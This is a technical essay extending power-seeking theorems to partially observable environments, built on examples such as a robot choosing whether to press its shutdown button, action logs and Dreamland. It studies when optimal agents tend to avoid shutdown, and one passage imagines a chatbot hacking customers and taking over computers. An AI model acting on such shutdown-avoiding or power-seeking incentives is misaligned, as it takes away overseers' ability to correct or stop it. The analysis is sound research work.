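The collapse can also occur without adding histories to the state. Turner points out that a fully observed environment with time-reversible dynamics behaves in much the same way, because each sequence of actions leads to a different state of the world.

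"Reversible" here means that the present state determines the past, including the agent's actions, not that the agent can undo what it has done. In the pixel environment, for example, the agent can undo any flip by repeating it, but flipping pixel 2 and then pixel 3 gives the same image as flipping them in the opposite order, so the image doesn't record what the agent did. If every action left a distinct and permanent trace, no two sequences of actions would end in the same state. With |A| actions, such a world needs at least |A|ᵗ possible states after t steps, so a finite world can have this property only for a limited time.

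A very detailed physical description might meet this condition. Two routes through a flat could leave the robot in the same room, with the same charge and furniture, but with slight differences in the air and the warmth of the floor. If goals could assign independent values to all such details, each of the robot's actions would again be equally likely to be best. Turner adds that reversibility does not have this effect without full observability, because an agent with a webcam sees only a small part of the state, and many different pasts look the same to it.

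### When chance affects the record

Turner doesn't settle the question for stochastic environments, but expects no interesting tendency there either for goals over action-observation histories. The swapping proof doesn't extend to stochastic environments, because relabelling histories can't turn a 50% chance of each of two histories into certainty of one.

In the panel problem we can calculate what happens instead. Suppose the robot is at B½ with one step left, and each possible next history has an independent value, uniform between 0 and 1. Going and waiting each lead to a single history, with values X and Y. Reading the panel leads to one of two histories with even odds, so it is worth M = (U₁ + U₂)/2. If M = m, the chance that X and Y are both lower is m². The probability that reading is best is therefore

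E[M²] = (E[M])² + Var(M) = 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24.

Reading is best with probability about 0.29 instead of ⅓, while going and waiting are each best with probability 17/48, or about 0.35. Averaging two values makes extremes less likely, so reading is the best or worst of the three actions less often than the other two are. Compared with waiting alone, reading is better exactly half the time, since M and Y are both symmetric around ½.

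This does not depend on the panel being useful. Pressing the button at A½ also leads to one of two histories with even odds, and is also best with probability 7/24, although one of those histories results in permanent shutdown. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds a general bias of this kind. Even if an agent's desires are random, rational choice favours options that "leave less up to chance".

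In a longer run, the same bias favours reading. Suppose the robot has several steps left and each complete history has an independent uniform value. With two steps left, reading first is best with probability 0.32. As the number of steps grows, this probability approaches about 0.67. After reading the panel, the robot faces no more randomness and can use all three actions to select the record it wants. If it delays reading, it must either do without one of its actions or accept the same gamble later, with fewer steps left to choose in.

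The figures for pressing the button at A½ are identical. In a long run, about two thirds of random goals over complete histories favour pressing it at once, despite the even chance that the robot will be off from then on. Turner's guess therefore needs qualifying, because the strong tendency in this example is to settle the uncertainty about w early and is unrelated to staying on.

These probabilities depend on the uniform distribution, and counting permutations does not give the same result for every set of values. Suppose one step is left, and one of the four possible histories has value 1 and the others 0. Reading is then strictly best in two of the four arrangements. If one history has value 0 and the others 1, reading is never strictly best.

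### Beyond optimal policies

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, his earlier post on the scaling law. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and said the same of his post comparing the three kinds of goal. He objects to the role that both posts give to reward. He writes that reward functions are not an agent's goals and that real policies are not optimal. Training usually uses reward to calculate how to adjust the network that chooses the actions. The mathematics may therefore be right about optimal policies without predicting what a trained system will do.

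The note refers readers to Turner and Tadepalli's work, which drops the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function used in training, and produces an outcome, possibly at random. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters make B more likely than A as make A more likely than B.

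A perfect maximiser can satisfy this condition, but so can a simple learning algorithm that tries each action several times and then settles on the one that seems best. A procedure that chooses the same action whatever its parameter cannot be retargeted away from that action.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple. Suppose training gives a fixed reward for each kind of item the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can collect only a key, while one who explores three more rooms can also find a sword. If the algorithm explores well enough to find both but produces a player that stays in the first room, the reward for a key must be higher than the reward for a sword. Swapping the two rewards makes the player leave. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first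 room, so no change to these rewards would make it leave. They speculate that better training methods will be easier to retarget and will therefore tend more strongly to keep options open.

Turner and Tadepalli also distinguish retargeting over outcomes from retargeting over immediate actions. The player has five actions at the start, one of which is to climb down a ladder. If a procedure chooses according to a reward for the first action alone, at least four times as many parameters make it favour the other actions as make it favour the ladder, even if every other action is fatal. A procedure that responds to rewards for later outcomes would tend to take the ladder if the other actions were fatal, because the player must survive to reach most of those outcomes. They consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

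Each complete action-observation history is both an outcome and a list of actions. In a deterministic environment with a fixed list of actions, let A and B be the sets of histories that follow two different first moves. For a maximiser, the exchange of values that retargets the choice from A to B also retargets it from B to A. The theorem then applies in both directions and yields a tie, as it did for optimal policies. Dropping optimality includes more kinds of agents, but someone still has to choose which outcomes to count. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they don't yet see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

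## Power when beliefs are the states

If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, its belief MDP is a finite MDP, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to it unchanged. But the theorems are then about reward functions on beliefs, most of which reward or punish the agent for what it knows.

### Rewards on beliefs and rewards on latent states

A modeller can give a belief MDP a random reward function either by drawing an independent reward for each belief or by drawing a reward function R over the latent states and giving each belief b the average b·R.

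With n latent states, n numbers fix a latent reward function. Among all the functions on beliefs, those of the form b·R therefore make up a subspace of at most n dimensions, however many beliefs there are. In the panel problem there are five latent states and seven reachable beliefs, and a latent reward function has to satisfy two equations:

r(A½) = ½r(A0) + ½r(A1) and r(B½) = ½r(B0) + ½r(B1).

Seven independent draws from a continuous distribution satisfy these equations with probability zero.

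Shuffling rewards among the beliefs usually violates the equations too. Suppose the reward is 1 at D, where the robot is off, and 0 at every other belief. This is a latent reward function. If we move the 1 from D to A0, the reward at A½ should become ½, but the shuffle leaves it at 0. Of the seven places where the 1 could go, only D gives a latent reward function. Of the 5,040 permutations of the seven beliefs, only eight turn every latent reward function into a latent reward function. These are the permutation that changes nothing and those built from three moves: swapping A0 with A1, swapping B0 with B1, and exchanging the three beliefs about room A with the three about room B.

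Turner and Tadepalli allow for a restricted set of goals, but their theorem requires that the set also contain the permuted goals. The set of latent reward functions does not meet this requirement when the permutations act on beliefs. For example, if the robot is at A1 and earns 1 only when it is off, it should press the button. No other arrangement of that reward over the beliefs is latent, so the only latent goal in this orbit is one that makes shutdown optimal.

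Permuting the latent rewards instead solves this problem. Any assignment of five rewards to the five latent states is a latent reward function, so the set of latent reward functions is closed under these permutations. Turner and Tadepalli do something similar in *Montezuma's Revenge* when they permute the rewards for keys and swords rather than for whole screens. The items on a screen determine its reward, just as the probabilities in a belief determine the belief's reward.

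### When ignorance pays

At B½, reading the panel and waiting have the same effect on the latent state, but reading also moves the belief to either B0 or B1. Because the optimal value is convex in the belief, the average value after reading is at least as high as the value after waiting. So no latent reward function makes waiting better than reading. With one step left, the two actions are equally good, because the robot has no time to use what it learns.

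When one step is left and each belief's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, waiting beats reading with probability 1/2, as it did when histories had independent values.

The two kinds of reward still disagree over a longer run. When γ is close to 1, only the state where the robot ends up matters. With latent rewards, knowing w is then strictly useful if the better room depends on w and being off is not the best outcome when w = 1. Otherwise the robot can do as well by staying in one room or by pressing the button without reading. For any five distinct rewards, reading is strictly better than never reading in 40 of the 120 arrangements and makes no difference in the other 80.

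Independent belief rewards give the robot two extra places to end up, A½ and B½, which it can reach only by staying ignorant. If it reads the panel, it gets the better of two rewards when w = 0 and the best of three when w = 1, so on average over w it earns M = (X + Y)/2, where X is the highest of two uniform numbers and Y the highest of three. The rewards at A½ and B½ are both below M with probability M². Reading is therefore best with probability

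E[M²] = ¼(E[X²] + 2E[X]E[Y] + E[Y²]) = ¼(½ + 1 + ⅗) = 21/40.

In the remaining 47.5% of cases, the robot does best never to find out what w is.

By the POWER measure, an agent also loses power whenever it learns something, much as it lost reachable states when beliefs were the targets of a side-effect penalty. With independent belief rewards, the robot's POWER at A½ is about 0.80 when γ is close to 1. Telling the robot w would reduce its POWER to ⅔ or ¾, an average of 0.71, because it could no longer reach A½ and B½.

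The problem is worse with the panel that is right only 80% of the time, because it produces infinitely many reachable beliefs. With independent rewards, some of these beliefs have rewards as close to 1 as we like. The robot can keep reading the panel until it reaches one and then stay there forever, so its POWER approaches 1 as γ approaches 1. With latent rewards, the less accurate panel doesn't change POWER in this limit, because the robot can take as many readings as it needs.

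| Panel robot at A½, uniform rewards, γ near 1 | Independent belief rewards | Latent rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that never learning w is strictly best | 47.5% | 0 |
| POWER | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Average POWER if told w | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| POWER with the 80% panel | 1 | 0.71 |

### Convexity and an upper bound

The figures for latent rewards illustrate a general result that an observation never lowers expected POWER if it does not change the latent state. This follows because POWER over latent rewards is convex in the belief. The POWER of a belief b is the average of V*_R(b) − b·R over R, scaled as before. For each R, the optimal value V*_R(b) is convex in b, and both subtracting the linear term b·R and averaging over R preserve convexity.

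There is also an upper bound. An agent that sees the latent state at every step can do anything that a partially sighted agent can, since it can generate for itself the observations it would otherwise have received and respond only to those. So V*_R(b) is at most the average of the fully observed values V^full_R(s), weighted by b(s). Subtracting b·R from both sides and averaging over R gives

POWER(b) ≤ Σ b(s) POWER^full(s).

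Kori and Watanabe give an example with a single reward function in which an agent that can't see its state earns at most 2 in expectation, in both the POMDP and the belief MDP. If it could see the state, it would earn 2.5.

For the panel robot at A½, the bound is ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ¾ = 17/24, or about 0.71. When γ is close to 0 and only the next step counts, the robot's POWER is 79/120, or about 0.66. It rises to the bound as γ approaches 1, because the time the robot spends reading the panel stops mattering. If someone disconnected the panel, POWER at A½ would approach only 49/72, or about 0.68.

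The bound does not determine which of two options has more POWER, and hiding the state can reverse their order. For example, an agent might have to choose between a corridor with two labelled doors and a hall with three unlabelled ones. Each door leads to a different room that the agent can never leave, and someone has secretly shuffled the rooms behind the hall's doors. Rewards depend only on the room and are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. If the agent knew which room was behind each door, the hall would have POWER ¾ and the corridor ⅔. Since it doesn't know this for the hall, each door there is equally likely to lead to any of the three rooms, and the hall's POWER falls to ½. A power-seeking agent that relied on a calculation for the fully observed problem would therefore choose the hall, even though the corridor has more POWER.

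### Lotteries over latent outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli's most general results start from a list of outcomes rather than an MDP. The outcomes may be states, whole trajectories or the receipt of an object. A goal gives each outcome a value, and the agent chooses among lotteries over these outcomes.

Let C be the set of all lotteries the agent can bring about, and let A and B be two parts of it. Roughly, Turner and Tadepalli say that B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping outcomes, each of which turns A into a part of B and leaves the other copies in place. If each of these swaps also maps C onto itself, then in every orbit of goals, at least n times as many goals make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A as make it more likely to choose from A than from B. This holds for any way of choosing that depends only on the expected values of the available lotteries,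 including maximising, minimising, picking at random among the lotteries that are good enough, and choosing better lotteries with exponentially higher probability.

A POMDP fits this description without rewards on beliefs. Each policy produces a lottery over latent outcomes, and the optimal value for a latent goal is the highest expected value among the attainable lotteries. Partial observation can only remove lotteries from C, and which ones it removes determines whether the theorem still applies.

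In the panel problem, we treat the latent state where the robot finally settles as the outcome. Six lotteries matter, and each gives probability ½ to a room with w = 0 and probability ½ to a room, or to being off, with w = 1.

| Where the robot settles if w = 0 | Where it settles if w = 1 | Attainable without the panel? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes |
| A | B | No |
| A | Off | Yes |
| B | A | No |
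| B | B | Yes |
| B | Off | Yes |

With a working panel the robot can attain all six lotteries, as it could if it saw w from the start. In two of them it switches itself off. Swapping the outcomes D and A1 turns this pair into the two lotteries that end in A when w = 1, and swapping D and B1 turns it into the two that end in B. The lotteries in which the robot stays on therefore contain two copies of the shutdown pair, so goals that favour staying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least two to one. By direct count, 80 arrangements of five distinct rewards favour staying on and 40 favour shutdown.

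Disconnecting the panel removes two of the six lotteries and breaks the symmetry. Of the four that remain, the two that involve shutdown share the outcome D, while the other two (A in both cases and B in both cases) share no outcome. Relabelling outcomes can't turn a pair that shares an outcome into one that doesn't, so the copy condition fails.

Yet staying on is still better for most goals. Suppose pressing the button is strictly best and room A is the better room when w = 0. Then D must have a higher reward than A1, or the robot would do at least as well by staying in A. Swapping these two rewards makes staying in A better than pressing. If B is the better room when w = 0, swapping the rewards of D and B1 makes staying in B better than pressing. Different reward functions remain different after the swaps, because the rewards at A0 and B0 don't change and can be used to tell which swap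 to undo. Pressing therefore can't be strictly best for a majority of goals. This argument needs different swaps for different goals, which the copy condition doesn't allow.

However, the majority is smaller than before. With uniform latent rewards, pressing is best with probability 13/30 (about 0.43), compared with ⅓ when the panel works. Pressing is now the robot's only way to learn about w, so a robot that never presses must choose the same room whatever w is.

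Some comparisons between actions don't require symmetry. If action a lets the agent bring about every lottery that a′ does, then no goal defined on the lotteries' outcomes makes a′ better. For example, no such goal makes waiting better than reading at B½, because a robot that has read the panel can act as if it hadn't. The extreme case is absolute power, which lets an agent bring about any lottery. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that convergence results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents can expect a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power.

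### A blind agent with nine latent states

In one example POMDP, the agent receives the same observation at every step. It starts at s₀, where going left leads to s₁ and going right leads to s₂. From s₁, going left leads to x₁ or y₁ with equal probability, and going right leads to x₂ or y₂ with equal probability. From s₂, either action leads to x₃ or y₃ with equal probability. The agent stays forever in whichever of these six end states it reaches.

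The belief MDP has only six reachable states: s₀, s₁, s₂ and three beliefs, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each split evenly between an x and a y. The graph no longer has random transitions, because the agent never finds out which of the two end states it is in.

If the agent goes left first, it can end at b₁ or b₂, but if it goes right, it can end only at b₃. Swapping x₁ with x₃ and y₁ with y₃ exchanges the lotteries b₁ and b₃ and leaves b₂ unchanged. A similar swap exchanges b₂ and b₃. The copy condition therefore holds with n = 2 if the agent maximises its long-run average reward. In every orbit, at least twice as many latent reward functions then strictly favour left as strictly favour right.

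Discounting weakens this result, because the rewards at s₁ and s₂ then also count. Finding a copy of the right-hand side inside the left-hand side now requires swapping s₁ with s₂ too. This swap still shows that right is never best in a majority of cases. But it maps b₂ to a visit to s₂ followed by b₂, which the agent cannot bring about, so the factor of two no longer follows. With independent uniform rewards, the probability that left is best is ½ when γ is close to 0 and ⅔ when γ is close to 1.

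POWER favours left at every γ. It is ½ at s₂ and 37/60, or about 0.62, at s₁, where it is the expected value of the higher of two averages, each taken over two uniform rewards. If the agent at s₁ could pick between two certain outcomes, its POWER there would be ⅔.

This confirms that the method can work for an agent that sees nothing, but the example is easy. Whenever the agent has a choice that matters, it already knows its state, so sight would not help it. The nine latent rewards also determine the rewards of only six reachable beliefs, so every reward function on those beliefs comes from some latent reward function, and the restriction that caused trouble in the panel problem is absent.

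Making s₂ lead with certainty to a single end state z is a small change, but it destroys the symmetry. No relabelling of outcomes turns a certain outcome into an even gamble, so the theorem no longer applies. Now suppose the five end states have costs 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in some order, and that nothing else matters.

- If z costs 1 or 2, right is always better. Each gamble on the left then has an average cost above that of z. This covers 48 of the 120 arrangements.
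- If z costs 4, left is better only when the costs 1 and 2 belong to the same gamble. Right wins in 16 of the 24 arrangements.
- If z costs 8 or 16, left is always better.

Right is better in 64 arrangements and left in 56, although left offers two options and right only one. With independent uniform rewards, however, left is better about 62% of the time. When a few outcomes are much worse than the rest, a guaranteed outcome is better under many goals than a choice between gambles. Partial observation often replaces guaranteed outcomes with gambles, so counting options is a poor guide to which action is better under more goals, unless the gambles match.

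### What remains open

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over to partially observable environments, but no theorem published in 2025 or 2026 appears to establish this for POMDPs in general. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that doesn't involve POWER or permutation counts: an optimal AI assistant must sometimes interfere with what a human can observe, even when the human plays optimally.

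A finite POMDP with a fixed number of steps has finitely many deterministic plans, so only finitely many lotteries matter, and the lottery theorem applies wherever the symmetries exist. Without a last step, infinitely many lotteries can matter. For example, the robot with the 80% panel can read until one result leads the other by any chosen number, and when γ is below 1, these stopping rules give different discounted lotteries.

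Infinite sets are a problem for the MDP proofs, which discard dominated options, meaning those that are not the unique best choice for any goal. In a finite set, the remaining options always include a best choice for every goal. In an infinite set, a goal may have no best lottery, only a sequence of better and better ones, and there may be no goal with a unique best choice. Truncating the run after many steps changes every value only slightly, but this can change which of two nearly equal actions is better, so a count of strict preferences could differ between the truncated run and the infinite one.

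When there are infinitely many beliefs, it is also unclear what a typical reward function on them would be. *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* describes parts of the original formalisation as a poor match for the intuitive concepts and looks for a measure-theoretic alternative, which it says is harder to work with. Latent rewards avoid this problem because they need only a distribution over n numbers, however many beliefs there are.

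Nobody has shown how common the required symmetries are. Turner and colleagues argue that many environments have them because they consist of similar rooms or of separate features that vary independently, but warn that irregular randomness can break the symmetries. Hidden states add randomness, but some kinds preserve the symmetries. If the probability of w = 1 were 73% instead of 50%, the symmetry of the panel problem would survive, since D, A1 and B1 all require w = 1 and swapping them does not change that probability. An unreliable sensor is more likely to break the symmetry, because its errors give different plans different mixtures of outcomes.

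*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the existing theorems for fully observed problems don't establish a strong enough version of instrumental convergence to support the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk. A theorem for POMDPs would extend those results to more environments but would not by itself answer that objection.

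## Whether adding a record of actions can remove an incentive

When nothing happens by chance and the state includes everything the agent has done, independent rewards give every action the same POWER. In 2021 a commenter who signs as Ofer turned this into an objection to POWER itself. Ofer imagined a student who describes each of her actions in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, the state graph becomes a regular tree. Turner (2021), in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, quotes the objection and replies to it. Over several exchanges Ofer developed it into the following argument:

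1. Anyone can add to the state of an MDP a log of the agent's past actions that affects nothing else.
2. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the logged states form a regular tree. With an independent reward for each of them, they all have the same POWER.
3. A log that affects nothing shouldn't decide whether instrumental convergence applies to an environment.
4. So POWER with independent rewards doesn't capture instrumental convergence.

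A small example shows what the log does. A robot makes three choices, each *left* or *right*, and then stays where it is forever. Choosing left first switches it off. It still makes its last two choices, but they have no effect. Choosing right first keeps it on, and its last two choices take it to one of four rooms. We assume that γ is close to 1, so that only the final state matters, and that each final state has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1.

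Without a log, four of the five final states are rooms, so staying on is best with probability ⅘. After the first step, the robot's POWER is 0.8 if it is on and 0.5 if it is off. With a log of the three choices, there are eight final states. The robot is off in four of them, one for each way of making its last two choices, and on in the other four. Its POWER after the first step is now 0.8 whether it is on or off, and staying on is best with probability ½.

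The first premise is true because a log of this kind is just a way of turning states into histories. The second is true only if nothing happens by chance and the list of actions never shrinks. The panel problem doesn't meet these conditions, because pressing the button at A½ can have two results. Turner accepts both premises for environments that do, so the dispute is about the third.

### The goals change along with the states

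Turner replies that adding the log changes the goals as well as the states. If each reward function R in the original distribution is carried over to the logged MDP by setting R′(state, log) = R(state), the same first actions are optimal for the same share of goals, so an agent that tended to avoid shutdown still does. But these rewards are no longer independent across states, because states that differ only in their logs have the same reward. Drawing an independent reward for each logged state produces a different class of goals, most of which reward the agent for what is in its log.

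This answers the argument when the set of goals is fixed. But Ofer is right that POWER, when calculated with an independent reward for each state, depends on the modeller's description as well as on the environment.

Ofer asked why the log should have this effect when it is a tiny part of a complicated world, like any blog or video recording. Turner answered that its size doesn't matter. The three-choice robot example supports his answer, because the result depends on how much weight the robot's goals give to the log. Suppose a goal is a random value for the final place plus some weight times a random value for the complete log. All the random values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

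| What the robot's goal depends on | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| The place only, with or without a log in the state | 80% |
| The place, plus the log at a tenth of the weight | 77% |
| The place and the log, with equal weight | 61% |
| An independent value for each logged state | 50% |

The third premise is therefore true of goals that ignore the log and nearly true of goals that give it little weight, but false of goals that can value every logged state separately.

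Ofer and Turner disagreed partly about what instrumental convergence means. Ofer gave the example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Turner agreed that POWER is constant there but saw no problem, because most goals over that text don't favour any particular message. Ofer replied that a capable enough chatbot that wanted the customer's money might hack the customer, take over computers and stop anyone from interfering. Turner said that even if the state listed the position of every atom on Earth, the problem would have the same structure as writing one string after another into empty slots, as long as nothing could stop the strings from appearing and each sequence led to a different state.

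He is right about the structure. But a relabelling that turns the chatbot's world into a row of slots also turns "the customer pays" into a complicated condition on strings. Goals about payment are a small and unusual class in either description, and they may well favour taking over computers in both. Turner used "instrumental convergence" to mean that most objectives favour an action, while Ofer weighted objectives by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them. A chatbot's world can have convergence in Ofer's sense but not in Turner's.

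### Logs that keep recording after shutdown

Turner also objected that the log is supernatural, because it keeps recording the agent's actions even after someone has blown the agent up. Ofer had suggested that a security camera in the robot's room could serve as the log. Turner replied that a dead agent can no longer influence what the camera records, so the usual reasons to avoid death apply.

If a camera replaces the action log in the three-choice robot example, there is one final state with the robot off and four with it on, because footage of a robot that is off is the same whatever it "chooses". Staying on is then best for 80% of goals, even if goals can assign a different value to each recording. The log cancels this tendency only because it records the robot's last two choices even when they have no other effect, which is again the question of inert actions after shutdown.

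Ofer then changed the example to an agent that keeps running but whose robot body is shut in a box, where it can't affect anything outside. If the box is a small enough part of the world, this is much the same as death. A camera inside the box would still record every movement, so the number of possible recordings would be the same as if the robot were free. This is a good reply for confinement, which is physically possible and leaves the agent with real choices, but it doesn't work for a shutdown that stops the computation, because the agent then has no choices to record.

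Turner's last point was that the logged state splits neatly into an action history and a world state, while other parts of an environment don't. Ofer answered that the argument doesn't need a neat split, because it is enough that someone could work out the complete action history from every state the agent can reach. Ofer's answer is correct for POWER with independent rewards, as it was for worlds whose states already record past actions. A neat split does make it easy to write down a goal that rewards a chosen sequence of actions.

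### Is the state encoding a fact or a choice?

Turner's post answers the more general objection that the theorems depend on subjective modelling. In its opening example, an agent can go down to a single permanent state, or go right and end up in one of three others. With γ near 1, three quarters of independent reward functions favour going right. A sceptic could say that the single state is really a million states that look alike to us. If the agent could choose among them, almost every reward function would favour going down.

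*MDPs are not subjective*, the version of the post on Turner's own site, replies that the sceptic's claim is factual and false. When engineers build an agent, they decide what its policy receives as input and what it can output. These encodings and the dynamics of the task determine the MDP. If someone claims that the screen on which a ghost has eaten Pac-Man stands for "5 googolplex" different states, we can check whether the agent's input distinguishes that many. Turner accepts that if it did, and rewards could distinguish them too, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

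Adam Shimi, another commenter, objected that this only moves the choice to the interface. Someone could encode Pac-Man with three states (the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after), and staying alive would then have no advantage in the count. Shimi thought that engineers have practical reasons to avoid both extremes, since they want few enough states to make the model easy to use but enough for the agent to play well. He expected encodings that balance these goals reasonably to agree about power-seeking in most cases.

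Turner replied that he doesn't need a unique encoding. To predict what the agents we build will do, we consider the environment, the encodings we might give them, and the goals we might assign under each encoding, then apply the theory. He thought it plausible that the encoding makes little difference in practice, but said he wasn't yet claiming this.

An exchange on the podcast AXRP suggests that adding a record can make a large difference. The host, Daniel Filan, asked Turner whether the content of Pac-Man's final screen matters. If the screen shows the score, a player who stays alive can reach many different final screens, and most reward functions favour staying alive. If it shows only the words "game over", all games end in the same state. Turner agreed that in this second case an agent that maximises its long-run average reward has no general preference for survival. He suggested using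 a discount factor slightly below 1 instead, so that the screens before the last one also count. The displayed score is a record of past play that creates the tendency to survive, whereas Ofer's log removes that tendency by adding final states that the agent can reach without surviving.

Turner's criterion is less conclusive than it seems when the agent has a memory. A footnote extends the criterion to POMDPs, though Shimi thought the choice of observations makes his own objection stronger there. If a language-model agent receives its whole text log as input, its states are histories by Turner's criterion. But its goals can't necessarily give a separate value to each log, because the code that calculates reward during training may ignore the log and use something the agent never sees, such as the true position of a robot in a simulator. Turner says the encodings determine which reward functions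 we can express, but this is true only if the reward is calculated from the agent's input.

So whoever builds the agent chooses its input, and after that the input is a fact about the agent. Either way, what the agent's goals can value is a separate question, and the answer to Ofer's argument depends on it.

### Every policy maximises something

The same freedom to value histories causes trouble for a claim about rationality. Coherence arguments aim to show that an agent that avoids certain kinds of inconsistency acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that this excludes no behaviour if utility can depend on the history. For any deterministic policy π, let

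U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a at history h, and 0 otherwise.

Following π earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so π is optimal. Shah's examples include a robot that twitches constantly and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with the same point and notes that a utility function could rate whatever the agent did above every alternative.

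Every policy is optimal for some reward function on ordinary states too, since a constant reward makes all policies optimal, as Ofer remarked. How we describe states starts to matter when we ask which policies can be better than all others. Suppose the panel robot is in room A and knows that the button works.

- If rewards depend only on the latent state, no reward function makes it strictly best to go back and forth between the rooms forever. Staying in whichever room has the higher reward would be at least as good.
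- If rewards can also depend on the current action, paying 1 for each *go* makes going back and forth strictly best. But no such reward function makes it strictly best to wait three times and then press the button, because the robot's state is the same each time it waits.
- If rewards can depend on the history, Shah's function gives any deterministic policy a higher value than every policy that ever behaves differently.

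In the first two cases, observing a deterministic agent could therefore rule out the claim that it strictly prefers what it does, but no observation could do so once histories are states.

Some defenders of coherence arguments reply that nobody meant to include such utility functions. One argued that training which grades an agent on later results would eliminate a preference for going round in circles. Others accepted this but pointed out that it adds a premise. The mathematics applies equally to utilities over states and utilities over histories, so the conclusion that an agent cares about outcomes needs separate support, such as facts about how people train agents. Similarly, anyone who claims convergence has to explain why most of the relevant goals don't depend on the log.

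### Narrower classes of goals

The obvious restriction is to let goals depend only on the state of the world. Shah doubted that this is enough unless the states are very coarse and include only features that people care about. A complete physical description of the world may effectively contain a record of past actions.

Another proposal splits a goal into two functions. The first, f, maps each policy to the features that count, such as who owns what at the end, and the second assigns those features a value. Most policies then produce much the same features, while a few can produce a wide range of them depending on how the agent steers. If so, most goals of this form will favour those few policies. The commenter who suggested this wasn't sure how to make it precise, and the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of f.

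A third restriction allows goals to depend on the past but requires some consistency. For example, an agent that prefers an hour in room A to an hour in room B shouldn't prefer two hours in B to two hours in A. This excludes Shah's function for most policies, but it also excludes some reasonable goals, such as wanting a short holiday in one place and a long one in another.

Ofer preferred to keep all the goals and weight them by simplicity, so that goals with shorter descriptions count more. A rule that assigns an arbitrary yes or no to every sequence of n two-way choices takes 2ⁿ bits to write down, so most goals that depend on the log would get almost no weight. Turner answered that many rules about the log are short, such as one that rewards a particular opening sequence of actions. He has mentioned a "somewhat weak" result of his own on power-seeking under a simplicity prior, but it covers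 only rewards on states.

For the three-choice robot, the rules "the first choice was left" and "the first choice was right" are about equally short. One favours being off and the other staying on, so they roughly cancel. Rules about the second choice favour neither. Short rules about the log would therefore weaken the tendency to stay on without reversing it, and the direction of the tendency would depend on goals about places.

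A simplicity prior has its own dependence on description, however. Suppose that a goal consists of a single favourite place and that each extra binary digit in its description halves its weight. If the language uses three digits for every place, the five places have equal weight, and 80% of the weight favours staying on. If the language instead uses the first digit to say whether the robot is on, and two more to name the room, "off" takes one digit and each room takes three. Then "off" has weight ½ and each room has weight ⅛, so the two sides are equal. Nothing about the robot or its goals has changed. In place of a list of states, the modeller now has to choose a language. (General-purpose languages can differ only by a bounded factor in the weight they give to any goal, but the factor can be large enough to change which action most of the weight favours.)

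Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that counting reward functions doesn't show what agents will do given the choices human designers will actually make. He modifies an example by Turner and colleagues in which most reward functions favour entering a room over shutting down. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem shows that most reward functions favour entering it. For the three-choice robot, replacing "off" with a Dreamland of 100 states would make entering it best for 100/104 (about 96%) of independent reward functions.

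Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They can say that a sophisticated agent would value all the states in Dreamland about equally, but that is a substantive claim about the agent's goals, the kind that counting was supposed to make unnecessary. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to keep those agents harmless.

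Dreamland is harder to dismiss than the googolplex of ghost screens, because a designer could build it and the agent could tell its states apart. Turner's remark about the ghost commits him to the second answer for independent rewards. But the easy fix doesn't follow, because Dreamland attracts an agent only if the agent's reward function came from something like independent draws over those states. A designer who rewards the agent for delivering parcels hasn't drawn rewards that way, so adding sheep to the environment would not change what the agent does. The first answer seems better. It also applies to Ofer's log, since it gives a reason to expect agents to value states about equally when they differ only in their logs.

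### Goals that histories can and cannot express

Restricting goals to states or observations also excludes goals that designers might want. In a discussion of corrigibility, roughly an agent's willingness to let people correct it, one commenter objected to every proposed domain for goals. The commenter argued that action-observation histories are too broad, because they let a goal reward arbitrary sequences of actions that have identical effects. But action-observation histories, observation histories and states are also all too narrow, because a goal defined over them can't depend on what would have happened otherwise. For example, whether people have control over the AI depends partly on what it would have done if they had chosen differently. The commenter considered letting goals assign values to whole policies, but found this far too general.

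A formal result about reward functions supports both complaints. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can specify with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no such reward function can express. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

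For example, suppose the panel robot knows the button is broken and may start in either room. The designer will accept a robot that always waits or one that always goes, but not one that waits in one room and goes in the other. Any reward on states and actions that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes waiting an optimal action in A and going an optimal action in B. The policy that waits in A and goes in B is then optimal too.

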